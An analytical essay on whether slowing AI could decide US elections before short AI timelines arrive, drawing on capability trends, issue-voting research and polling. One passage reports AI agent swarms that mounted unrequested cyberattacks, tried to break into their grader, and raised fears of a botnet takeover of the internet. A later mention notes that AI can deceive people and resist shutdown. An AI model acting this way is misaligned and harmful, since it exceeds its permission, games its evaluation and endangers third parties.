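# Can slowing AI become a decisive electoral issue in time?

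## What slowing AI means, and how many elections fall within short timelines

Most Americans tell pollsters that artificial intelligence (AI) is developing too fast. In a democracy, public opinion of this kind becomes law mainly through elections, and American elections matter most here because most of the leading AI developers are in the United States. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems, nearly everywhere the issue was on a local ballot. But in one post-election poll, AI ranked last among the reasons people gave for their vote.

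Voters decide a single question in a local ballot measure, but a race for Congress combines dozens of issues into one choice, so someone who would vote down a data center may still pick a candidate based on prices or party. Political scientists call the weight a voter gives an issue relative to others its salience, which is separate from the side the voter takes. An issue is decisive when it changes who wins, by switching votes or changing who turns out, or when the winners believe that it did. The definition includes the winners' beliefs because officeholders act on their own interpretation of an election, which may be wrong.

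Unlike most causes, slowing AI perhaps cannot wait several elections to matter more to voters. On short timelines, as people in the field call them, AI able to do most human research and office work will arrive within about two to five years, or between late 2028 and late 2031 if we count from the end of 2026. A law that came after that would be too late to delay those systems.

### From a building permit to a ban

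As a political demand, slowing AI means adopting any binding rule meant to delay more capable AI systems. The possible rules vary so much in strength that two politicians could both promise to slow AI but support very different policies.

One of the milder measures is a local moratorium, a temporary legal halt on building data centers in one town or county. A company that cannot build there can try another county and keep training models in its existing data centers. Moratoriums would slow the development of frontier AI systems, the most capable at a given time, only if so many places adopted them that developers ran short of sites and electricity.

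Limits on computing power restrict training directly. To train a frontier model, a developer runs a very large number of specialized chips for weeks or months. A law could cap the calculations in one training run or the chips one company may use. A cap below what the next model needs would delay that model. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations, so the government would have to keep lowering the cap for it to remain effective.

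Other proposals target recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their own successors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, included "speed limits" on it in an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). If AI-run research is what accelerates progress, such a limit would immediately slow the development of frontier systems. It would be hard to enforce, because the research takes place inside a company, on its own machines, and a regulator would need people inside to see it.

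A pause would forbid training any AI more capable than what exists. A ban only on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work, would let developers continue at full speed until they were close to building it. A ban that also covered precursors, like the one in a bill introduced in Congress in September 2026, could stop work much earlier.

The word "superintelligence" has become ambiguous. At the end of September President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI in general "Super Intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). A politician who talks about governing superintelligence may therefore mean banning machines that exceed human ability, or may just be using the government's new name for AI.

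Audits, incident reports and outside inspectors don't slow AI by themselves, but a limit on self-improvement would be nearly unenforceable without them. Data center restrictions, which local voters considered in November, constrain frontier systems the least of these measures. Stronger measures need Congress, a federal agency, a large state or an agreement between countries.

### How slowing AI entered national politics

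Calls for a pause go back at least to a 2023 open letter. Amodei thought they made little sense at the time, because that year's models could not act coherently in the world and studying them for longer would have taught little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, he changed his position and gave two reasons.

One, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was an incident involving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had mounted cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. They had also tried to break into the "grader", the system that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage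 was minimal, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He added that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

His plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where current law makes this coordination difficult. Last, democratic governments would try to negotiate an agreement with authoritarian ones.

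The same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, came out in support, as Day reported in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (2026). The leaders committed to less than that headline suggests. Altman agreed with Amodei in general terms, and his specific promise was independent evaluators. Musk replied only, "Dario is right." In his own essay, Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting the training of models, and in his November sequel he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His proposed law would slow AI in the sense used here, but it would fall well short of what many people picture when they hear the word "slow".

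Some critics accepted the diagnosis but distrusted its source. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives push companies into a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race while preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf sees this as a reason for the public to set the pace instead of letting the industry police itself. The objection is strongest against the voluntary first step. It is weaker against the November essay, which asks for legislation, although a law drafted to suit the leading company would raise the same worry.

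Politicians picked the subject up within days. On September 18 the Associated Press (2026) reported in a headline that potential Democratic candidates were racing "to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals". By the end of the month Trump and six AI companies had signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord does not count as slowing AI because it is voluntary, but it may still matter for elections because it lets an officeholder claim to have acted.

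All of this happened less than two months before the November 2026 midterms, which is late for any issue to reshape a campaign. The midterms were therefore an early test of AI as a national issue, and a poor guide to how much it could influence an election after a full cycle of campaigning.

### The electoral calendar and the pace of AI

The Congress elected in November 2026 takes office on January 3, 2027. The next federal general election, on November 7, 2028, will choose the president, the whole House and about a third of the Senate. The new Congress takes office on January 3, 2029, and the new president on January 20. A few states elect governors or legislatures in 2027, and local measures can go to a vote at almost any time.

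Those dates can be compared with two dated statements from the AI field, the first from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

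The second is OpenAI's target of having an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), dated September 6, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. March normally falls in the middle of the presidential primaries, and March 2028 is eight months before the general election and ten before the inauguration.

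From METR's report to the inauguration is 26 months. Divided by 3.6, that gives a little over seven doublings, or growth of roughly 150-fold.

| Date | Event | Doublings since METR's report | Time horizon if the trend held |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 3, 2027 | Congress elected in 2026 takes office | 0.4 | about 36 hours |
| March 2028 | OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher | 4.4 | about 570 hours |
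| November 7, 2028 | Presidential and congressional election | 6.6 | about 2,500 hours |
| January 20, 2029 | Inauguration | 7.2 | about 4,000 hours |

Four thousand hours is about two years of full-time work. The table illustrates pace and is not a forecast, because it extends one trend for two years and trends in AI have changed speed before. Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that older rate, they would double about four times before the inauguration, growing less than 20-fold.

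Cotra's essay also shows how hard forecasting is, even for insiders. In January 2026 her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours (with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66), up from about five for its predecessor, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her January guess, but the two are not directly comparable because METR had by then moved to harder tasks.

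*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A change of that size in the 3.6-month estimate would put the number of doublings before the inauguration between about six and a half and eight. The time horizons themselves were less certain, and one plausible error shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at this pace. More skilled people may have set the human times on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time itself, but the analysis could not test for this bias.

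Doublings of the time horizon may also not all represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of thirty. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the trend's earlier growth took relatively little improvement in AI. For longer tasks, difficulty again appeared to rise regularly with task length.

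The better argument for longer timelines is that METR's software tasks mostly have answers a computer can check, while most office work does not. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong, of the research group Epoch AI, tried six models on the group's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index.

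In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares AI time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google have published for their own internal work. A horizon here is the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If horizons on real work grew at the same rate as those on benchmarks, they would lag by about five doublings, or a year and a half. Naam thinks the lag is worse, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

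The main evidence for short timelines comes from Anthropic, which has not published comparable data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's recent progress at about twice its earlier rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that naive extrapolation leads to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how far the result applies to messy work. Faster AI research may also close the gap that Naam measures. Short timelines look plausible on this evidence but are far from settled.

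The difference matters a lot for elections. If these systems arrive at the end of 2028, one federal election comes first, and its winners take office too late to act. If they arrive in 2030, those winners would have a year or more to legislate. A five-year timeline includes two elections, since the midterms of November 5, 2030 would also count. A modest early slowdown could make time for another election. Amodei hopes that pacing might add "an extra year or two", which is about the time between federal elections.

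On the shortest timelines, any binding federal rule has to come from the Congress elected in November 2026 and the president already in office. The 2028 election could then influence policy only in advance, if those officials fear it will hurt them or their party.

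## When an issue decides an election

Officials have reason to fear an issue if enough people base their votes on it. Most opinions people give pollsters never influence a vote. Political scientists have debated which ones do since at least 1960, and their work gives a rough idea of how many voters the cause of slowing AI would need.

### What it takes to vote on an issue

*The American Voter*, a 1960 book by Angus Campbell, Philip Converse, Warren Miller and Donald Stokes, set out the classic conditions for voting on an issue. A person must hold an opinion on it, care about it, and see a difference between the parties. *Issue Salience and Party Choice* (RePass, 1971) recounts that on each of the sixteen issues the book examined, only 18 to 36 percent of the American public in the 1950s had an opinion, perceived what the government was doing and saw the parties as different.

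Some of those opinions were probably guesses. Converse later compared the answers that the same people gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960. He calculated that about half the sample answered at random when asked whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Another 30 percent had given no opinion, which leaves about a fifth with a view firm enough to vote on.

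RePass blamed the format of the questions. When people can only agree or disagree with a prepared statement, a passing reaction looks the same as a real concern. He preferred to let people name the problems that worried them, and found that their answers could change a lot between elections. Racial problems and civil rights made up 6 percent of the problems people named in 1960 and 21 percent in 1964, the year of the Civil Rights Act.

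Voters also cannot see a difference between the parties on an issue unless the parties take different positions. Pomper's *From Confusion to Clarity* found that between 1956 and 1968, Americans became more likely to see differences between the parties on issues such as social welfare and racial integration. Margolis (1977), in *From Confusion to Confusion*, replied that the studies reporting a rise in issue voting did not meet the criteria of *The American Voter*, or even their own. Clearer party differences make issue voting possible but do not prove that it happens.

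*Issue Voting* (Meier and Campbell, 1979) sets out a longer list of conditions. The candidates must take different positions. The voter must care about the issue, hold a position on it, know where the candidates stand and vote for the closer one. The voter must also have held that position before choosing a candidate. This last condition is the hardest to check, because people often pick a candidate for other reasons and then adopt the candidate's views. If a poll finds that people who want AI slowed mostly voted for candidates who promised to slow it, they may have chosen those candidates because of the promise, or they may have adopted the view after choosing them.

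To separate the two, researchers have to interview the same people more than once. During the 1972 presidential race between Richard Nixon and George McGovern, interviewers questioned 731 registered voters around Syracuse, New York, in September, again in October and again just before the election. On average across eleven issues, 21.2 percent of the voters passed a lenient test, which required them to call the issue important, stay on one side of it, place both candidates correctly and see at least a small difference between them.

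A strict version of the test required voters to rate the issue extremely important, hold nearly the same position for two months, and be certain that the candidates stood on opposite sides. On the average issue, only 2.7 percent of voters passed. On Vietnam, the strongest of the eleven issues, 36.8 percent passed the lenient test and 11.7 percent passed the strict one.

Meier and Campbell also found signs of rationalizing. Voters' choice of candidate in one interview predicted their later issue preferences better than their issue preferences predicted their later choice. But most voters had chosen a candidate before the first interview, so the survey missed when they decided. Among those still undecided in September, 55 percent voted in line with the issue preferences they had already stated, 30 percent voted against them and 15 percent did not vote. Chance alone would have split those who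 voted about evenly, so issues probably moved some of them.

The strict test may be too demanding when an issue is simple. Carmines and Stimson distinguished "hard" issues, which take some knowledge to judge, from "easy" ones, which people can judge by gut reaction. They found that people who vote on easy issues are no more educated, informed or politically active than people who do not vote on issues at all. Slowing AI down is an easy issue in this sense, and so is a nearby data center, but a cap on the calculations in one training run is a hard one. Candidates could therefore win on a promise to slow AI down and still not know what cap, if any, voters want.

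### Why a small group can outweigh a majority

Converse called the people with settled views on a subject its "issue public". Most citizens belong to a few issue publics and are close to indifferent on everything else. In *Government policy and citizen passion* (1990), Krosnick found that people whose view on a policy is very important to them tend to think about it often, see the candidates as far apart on it, and choose a presidential candidate because of it. If that is right, people who care enough will meet most of the other conditions without much help.

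Robison, in *Does Issue Importance Predict Learning about Candidates?*, followed the same Americans through 2008 and 2009 and found little sign that people who call an issue important know more about where the candidates stand on it. Some voters who sincerely care about AI may therefore never find out which candidate agrees with them unless someone tells them. Zaller, who had earlier stressed how political leaders shape the opinions people give in surveys, later gave more weight to issue publics, the groups of voters who care strongly about a particular issue, and described parties as their organizers. An advocacy group could presumably do some of this organizing.

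Counting how many people hold each view also ignores how much they care. Kendall and Carey, in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, illustrate this with two couples deciding how to spend an evening. All four have a preference, but three "don't much care", and it is not obvious that the fourth should lose a simple vote.

Voters who care enough about an issue to vote on it often prevail over a larger group who don't. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 voters favor a policy but none of them would change their vote over it, while 50 of the 300 opponents would. A candidate who sides with the majority gains nothing from the 700 and may lose the 50. Siding with the minority is safer until some of the 700 begin to vote on the issue too. A large polling majority for slowing AI would therefore do little by itself to sway candidates, but even a modest number of supporters who vote on the issue could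 have a large effect.

Issue publics are usually small. *Issue Publics* (Ryan and Ehlinger, 2023) tested a new way to identify them and concluded that they exist but are smaller and more particular than scholars had assumed. For *Municipal Issue Publics*, Vanhooren, Lucas and Breux surveyed more than 6,000 Canadians in 2025. About 45 percent named a municipal issue they care deeply about, and their answers fell into 32 groups, some as narrow as snow removal. If each person belongs to one group, the average group is about 1.4 percent of the public.

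Concern about AI could split in the same way. A worker afraid of losing their job, a parent worried about chatbots and a resident living near a planned data center may all tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, but they may want different laws, and only some of those laws would delay more capable systems.

Congress can still pass a major law on an issue that few people name as a problem. Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, made up only 3.8 percent of the problems that people named in 1964, and Congress passed it soon after the election. The president actively supported it, and RePass thought such support could itself raise public attention to an issue.

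### Bundled and unbundled votes

*Issue unbundling via citizens initiatives* (Besley and Coate, 2008) shows how policy on any one issue can stay far from what most citizens want, even when candidates compete for votes. This can happen because elections bundle issues together, and each citizen has only one vote to cast on all of them.

Suppose that 70 percent of a district wants AI slowed, but everyone votes based on prices. If 55 percent prefer the economic plan of a candidate who opposes slowing AI, that candidate wins. The loser cannot easily use AI to come back, since nobody is voting on it, and the winner has little reason to change position afterward.

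A citizens' initiative lets voters put a proposed law directly on the ballot and decide it separately from other issues. In the same district, a measure to slow AI would pass with 70 percent of the vote. Besley and Coate argue, with caveats, that initiatives therefore bring policy closer to majority opinion.

A ballot measure also gives someone who mildly favors it as much weight as someone who cares intensely about the issue, provided both vote. Ballot measures therefore favor large majorities that care a little, while candidate elections favor small groups that care a lot. This difference may explain why AI mattered so much in the local votes of November 2026 but had little effect on which candidates people chose.

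Matsusaka (2025) describes ballot initiatives as a central part of lawmaking in American states on subjects including taxes, abortion, the minimum wage and clean energy. But only some states allow them and the federal government has none, so they cannot produce a national limit on AI. Voters who want one have to seek it through their choice of candidates.

### How many votes it takes

Consider a race between one candidate who promises to slow AI and one who opposes it. Three numbers determine how far the issue moves the result:

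- *s* is the share of all voters who decide on this issue.
- *q* is the share of those issue voters who would otherwise have backed the candidate they disagree with on AI.
- *d* is the share of issue voters who want a slowdown minus the share who are against it.

Take 10,000 voters, and assume that *s* is 3 percent, *q* is 30 percent and *d* is 0.6. There are then 300 issue voters, of whom 240 want a slowdown and 60 oppose it. Of the 240, 72 would otherwise have voted for the opponent and now switch to the slowdown candidate. Of the 60, 18 switch the other way. The slowdown candidate gains 54 votes on balance and the opponent loses the same 54, so the gap between them changes by 108 votes, or 1.1 percentage points. In general:

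shift in the margin = 2 × *s* × *q* × *d*

A shift of 1.1 points would decide only very close races. Overturning a five-point lead with the same *q* and *d* would require an *s* of about 14 percent. That is more than the 11.7 percent of Syracuse voters who passed the strict test on Vietnam in 1972, and passing showed that they were able to vote on the war, not that they did.

All three inputs are assumptions. The 3 percent is close to the 2.7 percent who passed the strict test on the average issue in Syracuse, so it is a reasonable guess for an ordinary issue. The table keeps *d* at 0.6 and varies the other two.

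| Share deciding on AI (*s*) | Shift if *q* is 10% | Shift if *q* is 30% | Shift if *q* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 3% | 0.4 points | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 5% | 0.6 points | 1.8 points | 3.0 points |
| 10% | 1.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.0 points |
| 14% | 1.7 points | 5.0 points | 8.4 points |

*q* depends mostly on how closely views on AI follow party lines. In an even race where the two are unrelated, about half of the issue voters would otherwise have backed the candidate they disagree with on AI, so *q* would be near 50 percent. If supporters of a slowdown gathered in one party and opponents in the other, most issue voters would already be backing the candidate they agree with, and *q* would fall. An issue that becomes more prominent by dividing the parties can therefore change fewer results.

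In the formula, *d* is the balance among people who vote on the issue, which can differ from the balance in a national poll. If opponents of a slowdown care more than supporters do, *d* will be smaller than in the polls. If *d* is 0.2 (60 percent for and 40 percent against), the 3 percent in the example would move the margin by less than 0.4 points. The formula also assumes that *q* is the same on both sides, which is less accurate in a district that leans heavily toward one party.

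A voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. Someone who votes only because of an issue, or a supporter who stays home in disappointment, changes it by one. If 1 percent of voters switched candidates over AI, with 80 percent of them moving toward the slowdown candidate, the margin would move by 1.2 points. If the same number turned out only because of AI and split the same way, it would move by about 0.6 points.

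If both candidates promise the same slowdown, the issue moves no votes between them, however much voters care about it. The issue would look like a failure in any study of vote switching, even though supporters of a slowdown would have got what they wanted before election day.

### General elections, primaries and fear

An issue can change who wins a general election, and abortion seems to have done so in 2022. Standard midterm models predicted, on average, that Democrats would lose around 40 House seats, but they lost nine. In a Caltech dissertation, Kann tested several explanations with a survey and found that views on abortion strongly affected how people voted. Abortion had already divided the parties for decades, and the Supreme Court had just ended the constitutional right to it, so AI starts from a much weaker position as an electoral issue.

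To show that slowing AI decided an election, researchers would need to interview voters before and after the campaign. They would have to find that people who already wanted a slowdown moved toward the candidate who offered it, in numbers larger than the winning margin. Comparing similar districts, some with a clear choice on AI and some without, would also help. Exit polls are weaker evidence, because voters may name a reason that didn't affect their choice. In a wave election, when one party gains nearly everywhere, almost any issue its candidates talked about can look decisive.

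Fewer people can swing a primary, in which a party's voters choose its candidate. Suppose a district has 300,000 voters in the general election, half from each party, and 9,000 of them vote based on AI, also split evenly. One party's primary draws 60,000 voters. If all 4,500 of its AI voters take part, they make up 7.5 percent of the primary electorate, compared with 3 percent in the general election. Because the candidates share a party, party loyalty doesn't stop voters from switching between them, and *q* could be near 50 percent. With *d* still at 0.6, the margin would move by 4.5 points. If the AI voters turned out at the same rate as everyone else, it would move by 1.8 points.

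These turnout figures are invented, and primaries may not change much. Reviewing earlier research, Burden and Kim note that strong primary challenges from more extreme opponents are not particularly common and do not seem to push representatives toward more polarized positions. That research is about left-right polarization, and a challenge over AI might not follow the same pattern. The best evidence that AI can decide a primary would be an incumbent losing to a challenger who ran mainly on AI, with no scandal or redrawn district to explain the loss, and several such losses would be far more convincing than one.

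Politicians may also change their votes because they fear losing an election, even if they never lose one. *Guns and Votes* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2014) compared US senators at different points in their terms, which is possible because a third of them face re-election every two years. Senators were more likely to vote against gun control when their own re-election was near, and this was true both across senators and for the same senator over time. Only Democrats changed their votes this way, and only in states with a medium-sized group of pro-gun voters. Presumably senators can ignore a very small group and always have to vote with a very large one.

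*Guns, Environment, and Abortion* (2018) extends the argument to other issues that only a minority of voters care intensely about. In its model, politicians follow their own preferences early in a term, then move toward the single-issue minority's position as the election approaches. The Anti-Saloon League, which campaigned for Prohibition, relied on the same kind of pressure.

Politicians' fears depend on their beliefs about their voters, which are often wrong. Elmendorf and Wood (2018) review studies in which political elites overestimated how conservative opinion in legislative districts was. In other studies, telling legislators what their constituents wanted changed how the legislators voted. A good poll of a single district might therefore do more to slow AI than another national poll, but the legislator would also have to believe that some of the constituents who want to slow AI will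 vote on the issue.

During the Congress elected in 2026, researchers could test whether fear of the 2028 election is moving politicians toward slowing AI. A change of position after a serious incident would be weak evidence of this, because the technology itself might have alarmed them. A better test would compare senators whose seats are up in 2028 with those who do not face voters until 2030 or 2032, since both groups see the same news. If the first group moved further toward a slowdown, and did so as their election approached, fear of voters would be the most likely explanation.

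## How many people want AI slowed, and how firm the wish is

In most surveys, around two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast. That is a high upper limit on the share of voters who might base their vote on slowing it. Support for any particular way of slowing AI depends heavily on the alternatives pollsters offer.

### The pace of AI

In late September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei's first essay, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was about right. The margin of sampling error was 2.9 points. These figures are more trustworthy than most because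 NORC recruits its panel at random instead of letting people sign up.

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* gives almost the same result for February. In that survey, 63 percent said too quickly, 19 percent about right and 2 percent too slowly, while 16 percent were not sure. Nearly everyone in the AP-NORC survey gave an opinion, but the share who answered "too fast" was only slightly larger. Although the surveys were seven months apart, this suggests that the majority does not depend on people who would rather have said they didn't know.

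Other pollsters' figures vary more. In early May, 71 percent of respondents told the polling company YouGov that AI was moving too fast. When YouGov asked a similar question three weeks later, 71 percent of Democrats, 66 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of independents agreed, which puts the total several points lower. The lowest recent figure is from mid-September, when *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of voters in a new poll thought AI was moving too fast.

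A majority of voters already wanted AI development slowed before the 2024 election, in which the issue played almost no part. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a digest by a consumer advocacy group, lists an August 2023 poll in which 72 percent of voters preferred slowing it. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll, 66 percent of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow. The questions differed, so the lower figure does not prove a decline.

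Pollsters who repeated the same questions found that general worry about AI has risen. One of the later figures comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, and several more come from an April survey by YouGov (2026). The 2025 figures are from Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

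| Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44%, April 2025 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI's effects on society will be negative (YouGov) | 40%, March 2025 | 46%, April 2026 |
| Concerned that AI could end the human race (YouGov) | 37%, March 2025 | 45%, April 2026 |
| Concerned about power concentrating in technology companies (YouGov) | 74%, March 2025 | 74%, April 2026 |
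| AI's effects on society will be positive (YouGov) | 29%, March 2025 | 31%, April 2026 |

The increases of eight or nine points are probably real, but the two-point rise in the share expecting positive effects could be chance. Quinnipiac's figure had barely changed since March, so its rise came before the September warnings. In March, Quinnipiac also reported that Americans were using AI more even as their views of it worsened.

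Concern is greatest among older people. In a June survey for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 73 percent of likely voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* also lists older voters and women among the groups most likely to say AI use is moving too fast. Older Americans vote at higher rates, so the wish to slow AI is probably somewhat more common among voters than among all adults.

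### From regulation to a ban

People can say AI is moving too fast without supporting any particular policy. When Quinnipiac asked about policies, 91 percent of respondents said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86 percent supported requiring developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Quinnipiac also asked what American AI companies should do and offered four options. Slowing down was the most popular, at 47 percent, and another 30 percent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". In total, 77 percent wanted development slowed or stopped.

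A pause gets much more support when pollsters propose it on its own. In the summer of 2025, the polling company Verasight asked 1,509 adults about temporarily halting work, until rules were stricter, on AI that does most tasks better than people. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67 percent were in favor, slightly more than half of them strongly, while 16 percent were opposed and 17 percent were not sure. A year later, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported similar support for the bill in Congress that combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence.

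The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked 2,000 adults about several measures in one survey in the fall of 2025. Seventy-three percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64 percent supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. On superhuman AI, which the survey defined much as others define superintelligence, 64 percent wanted developers to wait for proof of safety or never build it. The full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), puts the share who said never at 30 percent. Support for a pause was nine points lower than for slow development, and support for a permanent ban was less than half that for a pause.

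Voters may also support a pause only because they dislike having no rules. The AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, tested this by asking 1,007 likely voters to choose between two policies at a time. One policy would set standards requiring developers to guard against extreme risks such as AI-designed bioweapons or loss of human control. Another would ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which amounts to a pause.

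| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

The ban lost two-thirds of its support once standards were an option. The institute interprets the 63 percent as mostly a rejection of the unregulated option. Such standards count as slowing AI only if they are meant to delay more capable systems, so most of these voters could get what they preferred without a slowdown.

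For a candidate who promises a pause, the opponent's position could then matter more than the size of the polling majority. If the people who vote on AI divide like this sample, leaving out those who are not sure, *d*, the balance among issue voters, would be (63 − 17) / (63 + 17), or about 0.58, against an opponent who wants no regulation. Against an opponent who promises standards, it would be (21 − 66) / (21 + 66), or about −0.52. If 3 percent of voters decide on AI and 30 percent of them would otherwise have backed the other side, the candidate gains about 1.0 points in the first race and loses about 0.9 in the second. People who care enough to vote on AI may favor a pause more than the average voter does, which would shrink or reverse the loss.

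Support also depends on which systems a ban covers. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This is also a conditional ban, but it would let models improve until they approached human ability, while the version that only 21 percent chose would stop progress at once. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October 2026 that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. A ban that applies only near superintelligence would probably win support more easily than a pause on today's models. On short timelines, though, such a ban would have to be ready well before anyone could see that it was needed.

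### Wording and sponsors

Advocates paid for several of these polls, and some of the questions favor their cause. Before asking about superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette told respondents that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within "months or even weeks". The description also mentioned enormous benefits, so it was not one-sided, but few voters will have read anything like it before an election. Verasight's question began by attributing the proposed pause to "some experts", which lends the proposal authority.

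Some respondents agree with almost any statement, a weakness of agree-or-disagree questions that RePass criticized in older election surveys. The 82 percent for the AI Policy Institute's control rule comes from a question of this type. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reduced this problem by asking people how far they supported government regulation that slows AI development and, separately, how far they opposed it. It then reversed the second answer and averaged the two, so someone who agreed with both statements ended up near the middle of the scale. The study also asked separately about bans on AI smarter than humans and on data centers large enough to train it.

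Quinnipiac, Pew and AP-NORC find similar or larger majorities, so sponsorship cannot explain the result. It may affect which finding gets the headline. The Future of Life Institute put "Prohibition" in its title, while the AI Policy Institute emphasized standards, though its poll found similar support for a pause.

The Future of Life Institute's poll also found that people who know more about AI want stricter limits. Among the quarter of respondents who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can do, 79 percent called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of the lowest scorers. But the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so people who follow news about AI's dangers would score well for that reason alone. That makes the result weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that fear comes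 from ignorance. People familiar with AI through work or daily use tended to want looser limits, with 39 percent of daily users and 52 percent of people working in AI supporting unrestricted development.

Opinions seem least firm on policies that people rarely hear about. In April, YouGov asked whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, and 31 percent said yes, 40 percent said no and 30 percent were not sure. Two months later, the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between a full block and two options that let states regulate, and only 16 percent chose the block. A campaign could probably change people's minds about a technical limit, such as a cap on computing power, more easily than about the pace of AI.

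### When slowing AI has a cost

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, a common argument against a slowdown. A business poll in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* had almost the same result in May 2025, with 77 percent wanting companies to get AI right even if progress was slower and 23 percent wanting rapid advances. Both questions make caution seem to have almost no downside, and few people would say they oppose getting AI right.

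In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its AI lead to China. A majority did, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. A year earlier, a majority had also preferred stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive, but most voters in that survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. A candidate who promised both stricter rules and a continued lead might therefore appeal to more voters than one who asked them to risk the lead.

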